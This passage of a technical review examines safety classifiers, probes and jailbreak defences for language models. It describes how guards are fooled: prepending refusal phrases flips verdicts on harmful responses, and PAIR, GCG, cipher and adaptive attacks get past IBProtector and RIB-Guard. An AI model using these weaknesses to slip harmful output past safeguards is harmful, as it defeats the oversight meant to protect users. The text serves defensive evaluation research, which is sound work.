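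Keywords explain only part of this pattern. The safe prompts in WildGuardTest have nearly the same mix of keywords as those in OR-Bench, yet precision on WildGuardTest is 92.6%. The results on XSTest's harmful prompts are even harder to explain by simple keyword detection. WildGuard caught 91.5% of these prompts, even though safe-associated words make up 36.2% of their text and harmful-associated words only 13.5%, a mix typical of safe prompts.

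Tasawong and colleagues also tried to reduce the reliance on keywords without retraining. Their method, *counterfactual inference*, runs the guard a second time on the same prompt with the words shuffled. Shuffling destroys most of the meaning but keeps the keywords, so the second score estimates their effect. The method subtracts a share of it from the original score:

adjusted score = f(X) − α·λ·f(shuffled X)

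Here α sets the strength of the correction and λ depends on how many keywords the prompt contains. Correcting for harmful-associated words at full strength raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words instead raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. The best setting improved the F1 score from 79.6 to 80.8.

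Moving the threshold for flagging a prompt also trades precision against recall, so this small gain is weak evidence that the corrected guard is better at recognising intent. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that removing the influence of keywords is not enough, and that training has to promote the features that should replace them. A bottleneck head would act during training, but its penalty does not by itself favour intent over keywords.

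### Refusals as a sign of safety

Feng and colleagues found a different shortcut in guards that label a chatbot's responses, which is to treat refusal phrases as a sign that a response is harmless. Developers often collect harmless responses from models that refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from models without safety training, so refusal phrases occur almost only in harmless examples. Of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data, 10,651 are refusals, and all of them are labeled harmless. But a response can contain a refusal phrase and then provide harmful content.

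One experiment measured how often adding a short refusal phrase to a harmful response, with no other change, switched a guard model's verdict from harmful to harmless. The table shows the percentage of 282 harmful responses for which at least one of three phrases, placed at the start, switched the verdict.

| Guard | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 37.7 |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | 21.7 |
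| GuardReasoner, 8B | 16.0 |
| LlamaGuard3, 1B | 18.1 |
| LlamaGuard3, 8B | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 8.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 6.0 |
| Two guards trained on Aegis2 data | 5.6 and 4.9 |

WildGuard initially caught 67.4% of the harmful responses, and refusal phrases reversed more than half of those correct verdicts. Three unrelated sentences changed only 0.7% of its verdicts, so the effect is specific to refusals. The smaller model in a family was usually more vulnerable than the larger one.

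The Aegis2 dataset includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, with many ways of declining or redirecting a request. The two guards trained on Aegis2 data were barely more sensitive to refusal phrases than to unrelated sentences. This is consistent with the training data causing the shortcut, although these guards differ from the others in more than their training data. The developers of LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard have not disclosed their training data, so Feng and colleagues could not check it for the same imbalance.

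They also repaired seven of the guards by finding and switching off the internal components most responsible for the error, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they considered. The average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, while the F1 score for detecting harmful responses fell by only 0.3 points. The guards recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before. This is a much better tradeoff than counterfactual inference achieved for keywords, but the method needs examples of the specific shortcut it is meant to remove.

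### Why probes fail on unfamiliar data

A probe might seem less exposed to such cues than a guard model, since it uses the internal representation of a capable language model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* with seven models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a support vector machine, a simple standard classifier, to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones using the final-layer activations at the prompt's last token.

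Probes were more than 98% accurate when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and malicious prompts from one of two other datasets, and tested them on new sources. The probes detected at most 30.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 43.4% of those in AdvBench, and in some cases almost none. Probes on larger models did no better. With Llama-3.1-70B and the better of the two training sets, they detected 13.0% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 16.7% of those in AdvBench.

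To find out what the probes had learned, researchers asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The edited prompts were all harmless, but the probes classified only 8% to 37% of them as harmless. Accuracy was 63 to 91 percentage points lower than on the original prompts.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rephrase the edited prompts while keeping their harmless meaning. In the combinations they report, accuracy was 20.6% to 36.5% before rephrasing and 82.7% to 100% after. The probes had apparently learned to treat a certain way of phrasing instructions as malicious. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mainly learn such phrasing and *trigger words*, which are words that often appear in malicious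 prompts.

They also point out that a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate. But that comparison used data similar to the training data, so it shows that the standard test is easy, and the probes may still have learned something that word counts miss. When asked directly, the language models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly. The models therefore contain information about harm, but the probes could largely separate the training prompts without using it, because the training data had no harmless prompts phrased like the malicious ones.

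Tsatsos trained his probes on a better dataset for this purpose, XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in both classes. He tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training. He measured AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 on four base models, while the best classifier that saw only the text scored 0.728. So probes trained on matched data can pick up more than keywords.

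Much of that advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, where the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts as harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

### Surface cues in defences against prompt attacks

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides harmful instructions in text that the model will process, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of the user's request. Developers train defences on examples of these attacks, in which the injected instructions often come late in the prompt and use a small set of typical phrases.

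In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether defences react to these features when no attack is present. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and measured how often the model refused to answer each. StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune the language model itself to resist injections. The table gives the percentage of questions refused on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

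| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

The defended models refused few of the first questions but up to 90% of the second ones. A second, unrelated task resembles an injected instruction, so the models may be reacting to the change of task as well as to its position. But in prompts with five questions, Mistral with StruQ refused questions more often the later they came, which suggests that position itself matters.

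Li and colleagues also tested five separate classifiers on 113 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. Lakera Guard rejected 58.5% of them, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts, and ProtectAI's classifier rejected 53.9% compared with 13.8%. These gaps overstate the effect of the words, because the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways. When the researchers removed the words from the 113 prompts, ProtectAI's rate fell to 23.8%, but Lakera Guard's fell only to 47.7%. The words therefore account for about three quarters of the gap for ProtectAI and less than a quarter for Lakera Guard.

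The third claim is that the defences also work poorly on unfamiliar topics. The supporting accuracy figures seem to be averages over the same two-question prompts, so they provide little evidence of anything beyond the effect of position.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test requires prompts from sources outside the training data. To measure the difference this makes, Fomin trained probes on all but one of his datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for every dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the ordinary test to 0.912 on unseen datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

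A classifier trained on the same model's activations could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy, so the probes could easily have used the source as a shortcut. Fomin doesn't claim that this caused the whole drop. When he removed 14 internal features that looked like shortcuts, AUC barely changed, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard methods for improving transfer to new sources, including reweighting the training data and removing the directions that identify each dataset, changed performance by −1.75 to +0.7 points.

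Testing on unseen sources is not enough by itself, since two sources can share a shortcut. Matched pairs can show which feature the classifier uses. Kale and Vishwanath showed the need for them in a study of probes that detect injections in the emails, files and web pages an AI agent reads. A classifier given none of the content, only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, reached an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98 on the standard test.

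They then compared each attack with two harmless versions of the same moment in the conversation, one with no inserted text and one with a harmless notice formatted like the attack. A probe trained on standard data wrongly flagged a median of 59% of the versions with no inserted text and 95% of those with a harmless notice. Adding such cases to the training data, with the same type of classifier, reduced these figures to 17% and 11%. The share of successful attacks caught rose from 91% to 95%.

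Each kind of matched example mainly removed the shortcut it was designed to break. When Kale and Vishwanath added only the versions without inserted text, the probe still flagged 89% of the harmless notices. In applications absent from the training data, false alarms stayed low, but the probe trained on all the matched examples caught only 58% of attacks written without special formatting, while the probe trained on standard data caught 89%. So a test on matched pairs should also include unseen sources and count missed attacks as well as false alarms.

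Guard developers have also started to train on matched pairs. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) includes 155,769 harmless counterparts of harmful prompts. Each counterpart changes the intent but keeps the topic and, where possible, the vocabulary. The data also includes about 21,000 examples listed under the name XSTest, so XSTest is probably no longer an unseen source for this guard.

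Evaluations should report the false-alarm rate as well as precision, because precision depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 99.03% precision for its guard on a test that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, although the guard wrongly flagged 9.05% of the harmless prompts. For both figures to be right, the test must have had nearly ten harmful prompts for each harmless one. If only 1% of prompts were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 10%. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower in real traffic, which contains fewer prompts with alarming words.

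Even false-alarm rates are hard to compare between papers. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a 4.80% false-alarm rate on XSTest for its guard, Arbiter. The paper that reports 9.05% describes this as lower than Arbiter's rate, so the two papers must have used different test data or settings. To compare detectors fairly, researchers need to run them all on the same prompts.

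The threshold for flagging a prompt can also distort a comparison. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and found that it caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. Choosing a new threshold with labelled examples from each test set would hide this failure. One of Kale and Vishwanath's solutions sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of an application's normal traffic, which requires no examples of attacks. A comparison between a detector with a bottleneck head and an ordinary probe trained on the same data should use the same threshold rule for both, so that a difference in threshold is not mistaken for a benefit of compression.

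## A bottleneck head on frozen activations: VIB-Probe

VIBERT trained the encoder and bottleneck head together, so the penalty could change what BERT computed. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) freezes the large model and trains only a small network on its activations, as Weingarten and colleagues did with BERT. The penalty then affects only which of the model's existing features the classifier uses. Probes that screen prompts work the same way.

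VIB-Probe detects hallucinations by vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. A hallucination here is a statement that the image contradicts, such as a mention of a dog when the photograph shows an empty street. The same design could instead be trained on any other yes-or-no label, including whether a prompt is harmful.

### What VIB-Probe reads

Each layer of a language model contains several *attention heads*, which work in parallel. For every token, a head computes a weighted average of vectors from that token and earlier ones, including those that represent the image. The layer then mixes the outputs of its heads. VIB-Probe takes the output of every head in every layer just before this mixing.

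LLaVA-v1.5-7B, one of the four models tested, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and every head produces 128 numbers per token. That makes 131,072 numbers per token, 32 times as many as an ordinary probe reads from the final layer. VIB-Probe reads them at the last token of the answer for yes-or-no questions, and at the last token of each sentence or labelled passage for longer texts.

A three-layer encoder reduces these numbers to 1,024 values, then 512, then 256, and two more blocks process the result. The rest is a standard bottleneck head with K = 256, in which a linear layer turns z into a risk score. Training uses the VIB loss, with β rising to at most 3 × 10⁻⁴.

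This penalty is mild. At 0.818 nats, a dimension like the one in the earlier example adds only 0.00025 to the loss, and 256 such dimensions add about 0.063. As with VIBERT's small weights, the penalty would be far too weak to remove a strong shortcut.

### Detection results

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on four datasets. POPE has 9,000 questions about whether an object is in an image, and in half of them the object is absent. AMBER also covers objects' attributes and the relations between them. For both, the researchers gave the detector right and wrong answers to classify. M-HalDetect contains image descriptions in which experts marked the inaccurate passages. The fourth dataset consists of captions that LLaVA-v1.5-7B generated for COCO photographs.

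The table shows AUC in percent, averaged over four vision-language models. Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each word. RepProbing is an ordinary probe on the final layer, MetaToken combines several hand-designed statistics, and DHCP trains a small classifier on patterns of attention between text and image.

| Detector | POPE | AMBER | M-HalDetect | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
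| Token entropy | 78.05 | 63.80 | 56.90 | 56.78 |
| RepProbing | 93.92 | 74.94 | 78.42 | 71.83 |
| MetaToken | 92.77 | 74.71 | 78.93 | 67.78 |
| DHCP | 95.10 | 83.70 | 84.76 | 72.98 |
| VIB-Probe | 95.92 | 84.46 | 86.71 | 74.95 |

VIB-Probe has the best average on every test, but its lead over DHCP is only 0.8 to 2.0 points. The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs. It also describes only training and validation sets, so the scores may come from the same data used to choose the settings.

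### Unfamiliar data

To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on the part of POPE whose absent objects are common, then applied them to the other tests. RepProbing's performance fell by 32.4% on M-HalDetect, while VIB-Probe's was more stable. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck filters out dataset-specific biases.

The comparison doesn't isolate the bottleneck, because RepProbing reads one layer and VIB-Probe reads all of them. When VIB-Probe read only the upper half of LLaVA-v1.5's layers, it did worse than RepProbing on both POPE and M-HalDetect, even on data like its training data. Reading more layers could therefore explain VIB-Probe's better transfer. A version of VIB-Probe with β = 0 would have separated this effect from the bottleneck's, but the transfer results don't include one.

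VIB-Probe's AUC also fell less than that of DHCP or RepProbing when the researchers rotated, blurred, brightened, or darkened the images. On POPE with LLaVA-v1.5, it fell from 96.5% to 88.8%, while DHCP's fell from 94.9% to 84.8% and RepProbing's from 94.7% to 76.9%. These edits degrade the images but leave the questions and answers unchanged, so a cue in the wording that predicted the label before the edits would still predict it afterwards.

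### Removing the penalty

Zhang and colleagues trained a version without the KL term for the setting where the test data resemble the training data. The table compares it with the full method and RepProbing by area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, which summarises precision across all thresholds.

| Model and test | RepProbing | VIB-Probe without KL | VIB-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5, POPE | 94.50 | 88.32 | 96.96 |
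| LLaVA-v1.5, M-HalDetect | 69.80 | 71.91 | 82.35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, POPE | 95.89 | 92.11 | 96.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, M-HalDetect | 71.13 | 67.34 | 80.79 |

VIB-Probe's KL penalty adds between 4 and 13 points, the clearest published case of the penalty improving a classifier on frozen activations. In VIBERT, by contrast, more than half of the gain on two tasks remained when the penalty was removed (β = 0).

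However, the version without the penalty is worse than the much simpler RepProbing in three of the four rows, which suggests severe overfitting. If the encoder's first layer reads all 131,072 numbers at once, it has about 134 million weights. M-HalDetect's training split has only about 2,560 descriptions, though each contains several labelled passages. The penalty may mainly be correcting overfitting caused by the large encoder. A smaller encoder or more dropout might correct it too, but the paper doesn't test either.

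### Using the detector to reduce hallucinations

The trained detector can also change what the model writes. When the risk score for a token exceeds a threshold, the method calculates how strongly each attention head contributes to the score. If o is the attention head's output and g is the gradient of the score with respect to o, the contribution is the product g·o. The method selects the 5% of attention heads with the largest contributions in either direction, about 51 of the 1,024 in LLaVA-v1.5. It multiplies each one's output by

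1 − λ·max(0, g·o)

and generates the token again. Only attention heads that raise the risk are weakened.

With LLaVA-v1.5, VIB-Probe reduced the share of captions that mention at least one absent object from 59.3% to 44.9%. PAI, an existing method that strengthens attention to the image, reduced it to 46.7%. On POPE, VIB-Probe raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.7%, slightly below PAI's 84.0%.

The size of the effect is puzzling, because Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.001. At that setting, g·o would have to reach 100 to weaken an attention head by a tenth, so the published formula may omit a scaling factor. They also didn't try selecting heads with an ordinary probe, which would show whether the bottleneck matters for the selection.

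### Tests on harmful text

No published study appears to compare a VIB head with an ordinary head on frozen activations for harmful prompts, jailbreaks, toxicity, hate speech, prompt injection or phishing. Xu and colleagues' jailbreak tests of DisIB come close, but they measured how often attacks succeeded, not how well the model detected them. Fehr and colleagues' toxic comment classifier has its bottleneck inside the attention mechanism instead of in a head.

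Researchers have compressed activations for harm detection in other ways. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, optionally applies principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which activations vary most. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) breaks activations down into a few shared patterns before classifying them. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use linear probes to select the neurons most relevant to safety, and report that their method outperforms open-source guard models on unseen benchmarks. None of these methods penalises I(X;Z). Principal component analysis also doesn't use the labels, so it would keep a prompt's topic if topic accounts for much of the variation.

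*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reviews recent probe designs that go beyond a linear layer. It covers attention, moving averages and sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a few active features, but no bottleneck heads. *JailMeter* (2026) does use the bottleneck idea, but to trim a chatbot's response before judging whether a jailbreak succeeded.

The nearest direct test concerns phishing emails. Nguyen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *An Innovative Information Theory-based Approach to Tackle and Enhance The Transparency* *in Phishing Detection*, built a classifier called AI2TALE that also shows users which sentence makes an email suspicious. It trains its own small network from scratch and applies the bottleneck to sentences instead of a language model's activations. One network gives each sentence i a probability ωᵢ of being selected, and a second network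 classifies the email from the selected sentences. The bottleneck term is

β·Σ ωᵢ‖xᵢ‖² / (2σ²)

where xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the sentence and σ is a small constant. Selecting fewer sentences lowers the penalty. But training also adjusts the representations, so the model can lower the penalty just by shrinking them, as with CEIB's length penalty.

The selecting network could also signal the label through its choice of sentences, for example by always picking the first sentence of a phishing email and the last sentence of a harmless one. Nguyen and colleagues' second addition is therefore to train the classifier on random selections too, which forces it to learn from what the sentences contain.

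In an experiment with about 40,000 emails, half of them phishing, AI2TALE classified each test email from its single most important sentence. Accuracy was 99.33% with both additions and 98.92% with neither. The difference is about 16 of roughly 4,000 test emails, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from the bottleneck. Among the competing methods, the best scored 98.40% and the worst, VIBI, which also uses an information bottleneck, scored 96.65%.

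The data also make it hard to say whether AI2TALE avoids shortcuts. Five of the seven email collections contain phishing or fraud, while another consists of emails from the energy company Enron. Any sentence that reveals the source therefore helps predict the label, and the random split puts every source in both the training and test data. Nguyen and colleagues score the selected sentences by whether they contain words typical of manipulation, such as "act now", so a detector that had learned only those keywords would do well on this measure.

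### Converting a safety probe

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) describes an ordinary probe that would be easy to convert to a VIB probe. Each prompt passes through a frozen Llama-3.1-8B, and a six-layer network uses the final layer's 4,096 activations at the last token to label the prompt as harmful or harmless. The network's layers have 2,048, 2,048, 512, 512, 64 and 2 outputs, with dropout in all but the last. The table gives the results in percent, with F1 scores for WildGuard where the paper reports them.

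| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 | WildGuard F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 99.7 | 98.5 | 99.1 | |
| BeaverTails | 84.1 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 84.4 |
| Aegis2 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 83.5 | 81.9 |

The probe takes less than a millisecond and performs about as well as WildGuard. Khatri and colleagues used only WildJailbreak's direct requests, not its jailbreaks, and report no tests on a dataset other than the one used for training. The 99.1% therefore doesn't show whether the probe recognises harm or a feature of how the prompts were written. This is a concern because *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe that separated two harmless collections of text better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

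The simplest conversion replaces the whole six-layer network with a bottleneck head that reads the 4,096 numbers directly. With K = 256, one linear layer for the means needs 4,096 × 256 weights and 256 constants, or 1,048,832 parameters. The layer for the standard deviations needs the same number, and the output layer needs 514. The total is 2,098,178, about 15% of the original network's size. (Khatri and colleagues give that size as 12.6 million parameters, but the layers they list add up to 13.9 million.)

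At test time, however, this head is equivalent to a linear probe, which needs only 8,194 parameters, because z equals its mean, a linear function of the activations, and the output layer is also linear. The noise and penalty can change which linear probe results from training, but the head can't represent anything more complex. If it did better than the six-layer network on unfamiliar data, the reason might be that linear probes transfer better.

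A cleaner comparison keeps the first five layers and puts the bottleneck just before the output layer, where the network has 64 numbers. With K = 64, the means and standard deviations need 4,160 parameters each, so the network grows by 8,320, or 0.06%. The only other changes are that the output layer takes z as input instead of the original 64 numbers, and the cross-entropy loss gains the term β·KL.

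A control with β = 0, as in VIBERT's ablation, would show what the penalty contributes. Training without a penalty can shrink the noise to almost nothing, so measuring what the noise contributes requires a second control with fixed noise and no penalty, like the reduced version of DisIB.

All versions should then be tested on prompts from a source absent from training. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, show how far the scores of ordinary heads can fall in such a test. They trained three heads on a frozen Llama-3.2-3B and tested them on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. The first head takes the average or maximum over tokens and layers. The second learns how much weight to give each token and layer, and the third uses a larger attention network. The table shows F1 scores for heads trained on ToxicChat and for heads trained on WildGuardMix,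 a different safety dataset.

| Head | Added parameters | Trained on ToxicChat | Trained on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | 3,000 | 73.53 | 53.33 |
| Learned weights | 100,000 | 80.49 | 64.81 |
| Attention network | 35 million | 84.51 | 72.88 |

The losses range from 11.6 points for the largest head to 20.2 for the smallest, so fewer parameters did not mean better transfer. Part of each loss may come from the two datasets defining harm differently, which no bottleneck could fix. To show that the bottleneck helps transfer, a bottleneck version of the attention network trained on WildGuardMix would have to score clearly above 72.88 and beat the same network trained with β = 0, without using ToxicChat labels to choose β.

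## Compressing the prompt itself: IBProtector and RIB-Guard

In the classifiers described so far, z is a list of numbers inside a network. IBProtector and RIB-Guard put the bottleneck in front of a chatbot and pass on only some of the prompt's words, so z is a shortened prompt. Neither method labels prompts as safe or unsafe when in use. Many jailbreaks surround a harmful request with text that makes the chatbot less likely to refuse it. If the bottleneck removes that text and leaves the request, the chatbot's safety training should make it refuse.

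### How IBProtector chooses words

*Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual loss, β·I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), where Z is the shortened prompt and Y is the reply the chatbot should give: a refusal for a harmful prompt and an ordinary answer for a harmless one.

A small *extractor*, made up of the 1.1-billion-parameter language model TinyLlama and one extra layer, gives each token in the prompt a probability π of being kept. IBProtector randomly keeps or drops each token according to these probabilities, replaces each dropped token with a full stop, and passes the result to the chatbot. Training adjusts only the extractor's last layers and leaves the chatbot unchanged.

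The information in a whole prompt is too hard to compute, so the compression penalty applies to the keep-or-drop decisions:

Σ [ π·ln(π/r) + (1 − π)·ln((1 − π)/(1 − r)) ]

The sum runs over all tokens, and r is the share of tokens to keep, 0.5 by default. At that setting, a token with π = 0.9 adds 0.368 nats to the sum, and one the extractor is certain to keep or drop (π = 1 or π = 0) adds 0.693 nats.

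This form prevents the extractor from filling the shortened prompt with words like "the", which a penalty on true mutual information could allow because they carry little information. The penalty on decisions applies to every word at the same rate. Liu and colleagues present it as an upper bound on I(X;Z), but it can't be one, because an extractor that keeps every token with probability 0.5 incurs no penalty and still lets about half of the prompt through.

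The prediction part of the loss has two terms. One is the cross-entropy of the expected reply, given the shortened prompt. The other is the KL divergence between the chatbot's word probabilities under the shortened prompt and under the original. The KL term guards against a second trivial solution, in which the extractor encodes the right reply in an arbitrary pattern of words, the same loophole that AI2TALE's sentence selector had. The two terms conflict for a successful jailbreak, because the expected reply is a refusal but the original prompt makes the chatbot likely to comply. The conflict is probably strongest over the first few words of the reply, since a chatbot that has begun to refuse will usually continue.

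A last term, with weight λ, penalises differences in π between neighbouring tokens, so that the extractor keeps phrases instead of scattered words. The total is

prediction terms + β·(penalty on decisions + λ·continuity term)

with β = 0.5 and λ = 1.

A simplified calculation shows which part does the selecting. Suppose that keeping one token lowers the prediction terms by Δ nats, and ignore the continuity term and all other tokens. With r = 0.5, the loss is lowest at

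π = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/β))

At β = 0.5, the extractor keeps a token 88% of the time if it helps by 1 nat, 50% if it makes no difference, and 12% if it hurts by 1 nat. The prediction terms therefore identify the wrapper, and the compression penalty mostly makes the extractor's choices less certain.

Training sends gradients back through the chatbot to the extractor, so the developer needs access to the chatbot's internals, and both models must split text into tokens the same way. For chatbots available only through an online service, Liu and colleagues outline a reinforcement learning variant that would reward the extractor when the sentence embedding of the chatbot's reply is similar to that of the expected reply. They did not test it, and the published reward has a minus sign, presumably a mistake, that would favour dissimilar replies.

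### How well IBProtector works

The main tests use two automated attacks, GCG and PAIR. GCG adds a string of tokens found by optimisation, which usually looks like gibberish. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request as fluent text until the chatbot complies. Liu and colleagues trained the extractor on 400 prompts from each attack and 400 trivia questions, which took about 15 to 25 minutes. They tested it on 120 other prompts from each attack and 230 other questions. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of trivia questions that the chatbot answered.

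| Chatbot | Defence | PAIR | GCG | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | None | 87.5 | 82.5 | 97.8 |
| | Fine-tuning | 62.5 | 32.5 | 94.8 |
| | SmoothLLM | 68.3 | 24.2 | 90.9 |
| | Semantic smoothing | 20.0 | 1.7 | 95.7 |
| | IBProtector | 19.2 | 1.7 | 96.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | None | 67.5 | 27.5 | 98.7 |
| | Fine-tuning | 47.5 | 12.5 | 97.0 |
| | SmoothLLM | 43.3 | 4.2 | 95.2 |
| | Semantic smoothing | 40.8 | 10.0 | 96.5 |
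| | IBProtector | 16.7 | 0.8 | 97.0 |

SmoothLLM changes random characters in the prompt, and semantic smoothing has a language model summarise it. Both normally use a majority vote over several altered copies, but here they used only one copy, which probably weakened them. Under PAIR, IBProtector beats semantic smoothing by one prompt out of 120 on Vicuna and by a large margin on LLaMA-2. It takes an average of 4.89 seconds per prompt, compared with 4.59 without a defence and 9.28 with semantic smoothing. Fine-tuning the chatbot on the same 1,200 examples worked much less well than IBProtector.

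The scoring makes the numbers hard to interpret. An attack counts as successful if the reply contains no phrase from a fixed list of refusals, and a trivia question counts as answered by the same rule, even if the answer is wrong. On LLaMA-2, 67.5% of PAIR attacks succeeded, yet GPT-4 gave the replies an average rating of 1.617 on a scale where 1 is a refusal and 5 is full compliance. Many of the successes evidently did little harm. IBProtector lowered the average rating to 1.125 on LLaMA-2 and from 3.008 to 1.483 on Vicuna, so the defence does more than change the phrasing of replies.

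One published example shows how the measure can go wrong. PAIR produced a harmless-sounding question about making online content visible to a large audience, which LLaMA-2 answered. After IBProtector masked part of the question, LLaMA-2 responded that it was unclear and potentially harmful. This would count as a successful defence under the phrase list, but an ordinary user asking the same question would also have been refused.

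Garbled text can by itself make a chatbot refuse. When Liu and colleagues used random tokens instead of full stops as filler, PAIR's success rate on LLaMA-2 fell to 1.7%, but the chatbot answered only 67.4% of the trivia questions. With full stops it answered 97.0%, so IBProtector leaves trivia questions usable. However, all the harmless training examples were also trivia questions, so the extractor could have learned to preserve such questions and break up anything phrased as an instruction.

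Most of the filters compared had little effect in a separate test with 100 harmless questions containing mild swear words. XSTest or OR-Bench would have been a better check, because swear words are not the words that mislead guard models.

### Transfer to other attacks and chatbots

IBProtector also reduced the combined success rate of three attacks absent from its training data, from 88.6% to 18.9% on Vicuna and from 29.0% to 0.7% on LLaMA-2. SmoothLLM lowered the rate only to 81.1% on Vicuna and raised it to 35.5% on LLaMA-2. An extractor trained with Vicuna-13B also reduced PAIR's success on other chatbots, including GPT-4, without retraining.

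Liu and colleagues also tested attacks that encode the request in a cipher. On GPT-4, IBProtector reduced the success rate of one such attack from 56% to 24%. But they applied the defence before encoding the text, whereas a deployed extractor would receive the text already encoded.

IBProtector was weaker against an attacker who could adapt to it, and it slowed the attack but did not stop it. With up to 20 rounds of rewriting against the protected chatbot, PAIR succeeded on 52% of 50 requests on Vicuna, down from 92% without a defence, and on 36% on LLaMA-2, down from 52%. The average number of rounds on Vicuna rose from 6.1 to 15.6.

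### RIB-Guard: learning from replies alone

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RIB-Guard*, trained an extractor like IBProtector's without access to the chatbot's internals. For each training prompt, the extractor draws one set of keep-or-drop decisions, the chatbot replies to the shortened prompt, and the method computes a single score:

score = −λₛ·risk + λᵤ·usefulness − λᵣ·KL(extractor ‖ initial extractor) − β·(penalty on decisions + λ·continuity term)

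A judge based on GPT-4 rates usefulness, rewarding helpful answers to harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones. The KL term limits how far the extractor drifts from its starting point.

The extractor learns by *REINFORCE*, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes a set of decisions more likely if its score beats a running average. Less likely decisions cause larger changes. Suppose a score is 0.3 above average and a token's probability of being kept, π, is 0.6. If the extractor kept the token, REINFORCE raises π's logit in proportion to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If it dropped the token, REINFORCE lowers the logit in proportion to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. All tokens share one score, even if removing a single phrase caused the whole improvement, so this signal is much noisier than IBProtector's gradients. Training also requires a chatbot reply for every prompt on every pass through the data.

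The risk term comes from a *safety head*, a small classifier that estimates how harmful the shortened prompt still is. Cai and colleagues train it in advance on harmful and harmless prompts and then freeze it. The safety head gives the extractor a signal that does not depend on whether this particular chatbot refuses. Once training ends, only the extractor and the chatbot run.

The safety head puts a harmful-prompt classifier back into the design, and that classifier may learn shortcuts. The paper's notation suggests that the head learns from the same data as the extractor, whose harmful prompts are jailbreaks and harmless ones are trivia questions. If so, the head could separate the two by sentence form, much as questions became a sign of safety in WildGuard's training data. Cai and colleagues report neither the head's accuracy nor a test on harmless prompts with alarming words. The extractor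 would learn to delete whatever cues the head relies on. Deleting an alarming word might lower the risk estimate but also remove what the chatbot needs to recognise the request, although the reward for refusals discourages such deletions.

### RIB-Guard's results

The test sets follow the earlier design, with 120 prompts from each attack and 230 trivia questions.

| Chatbot | Defence | PAIR | GCG | Questions answered |
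|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | None | 67.5 | 27.5 | 98.7 |
| | IBProtector | 16.7 | 0.8 | 97.0 |
| | RIB-Guard | 12.9 | 0.4 | 97.2 |
| GPT-4 | None | 24.6 | 8.3 | 99.1 |
| | SmoothLLM | 22.1 | 7.2 | 98.8 |
| | RIB-Guard | 19.8 | 6.1 | 98.9 |

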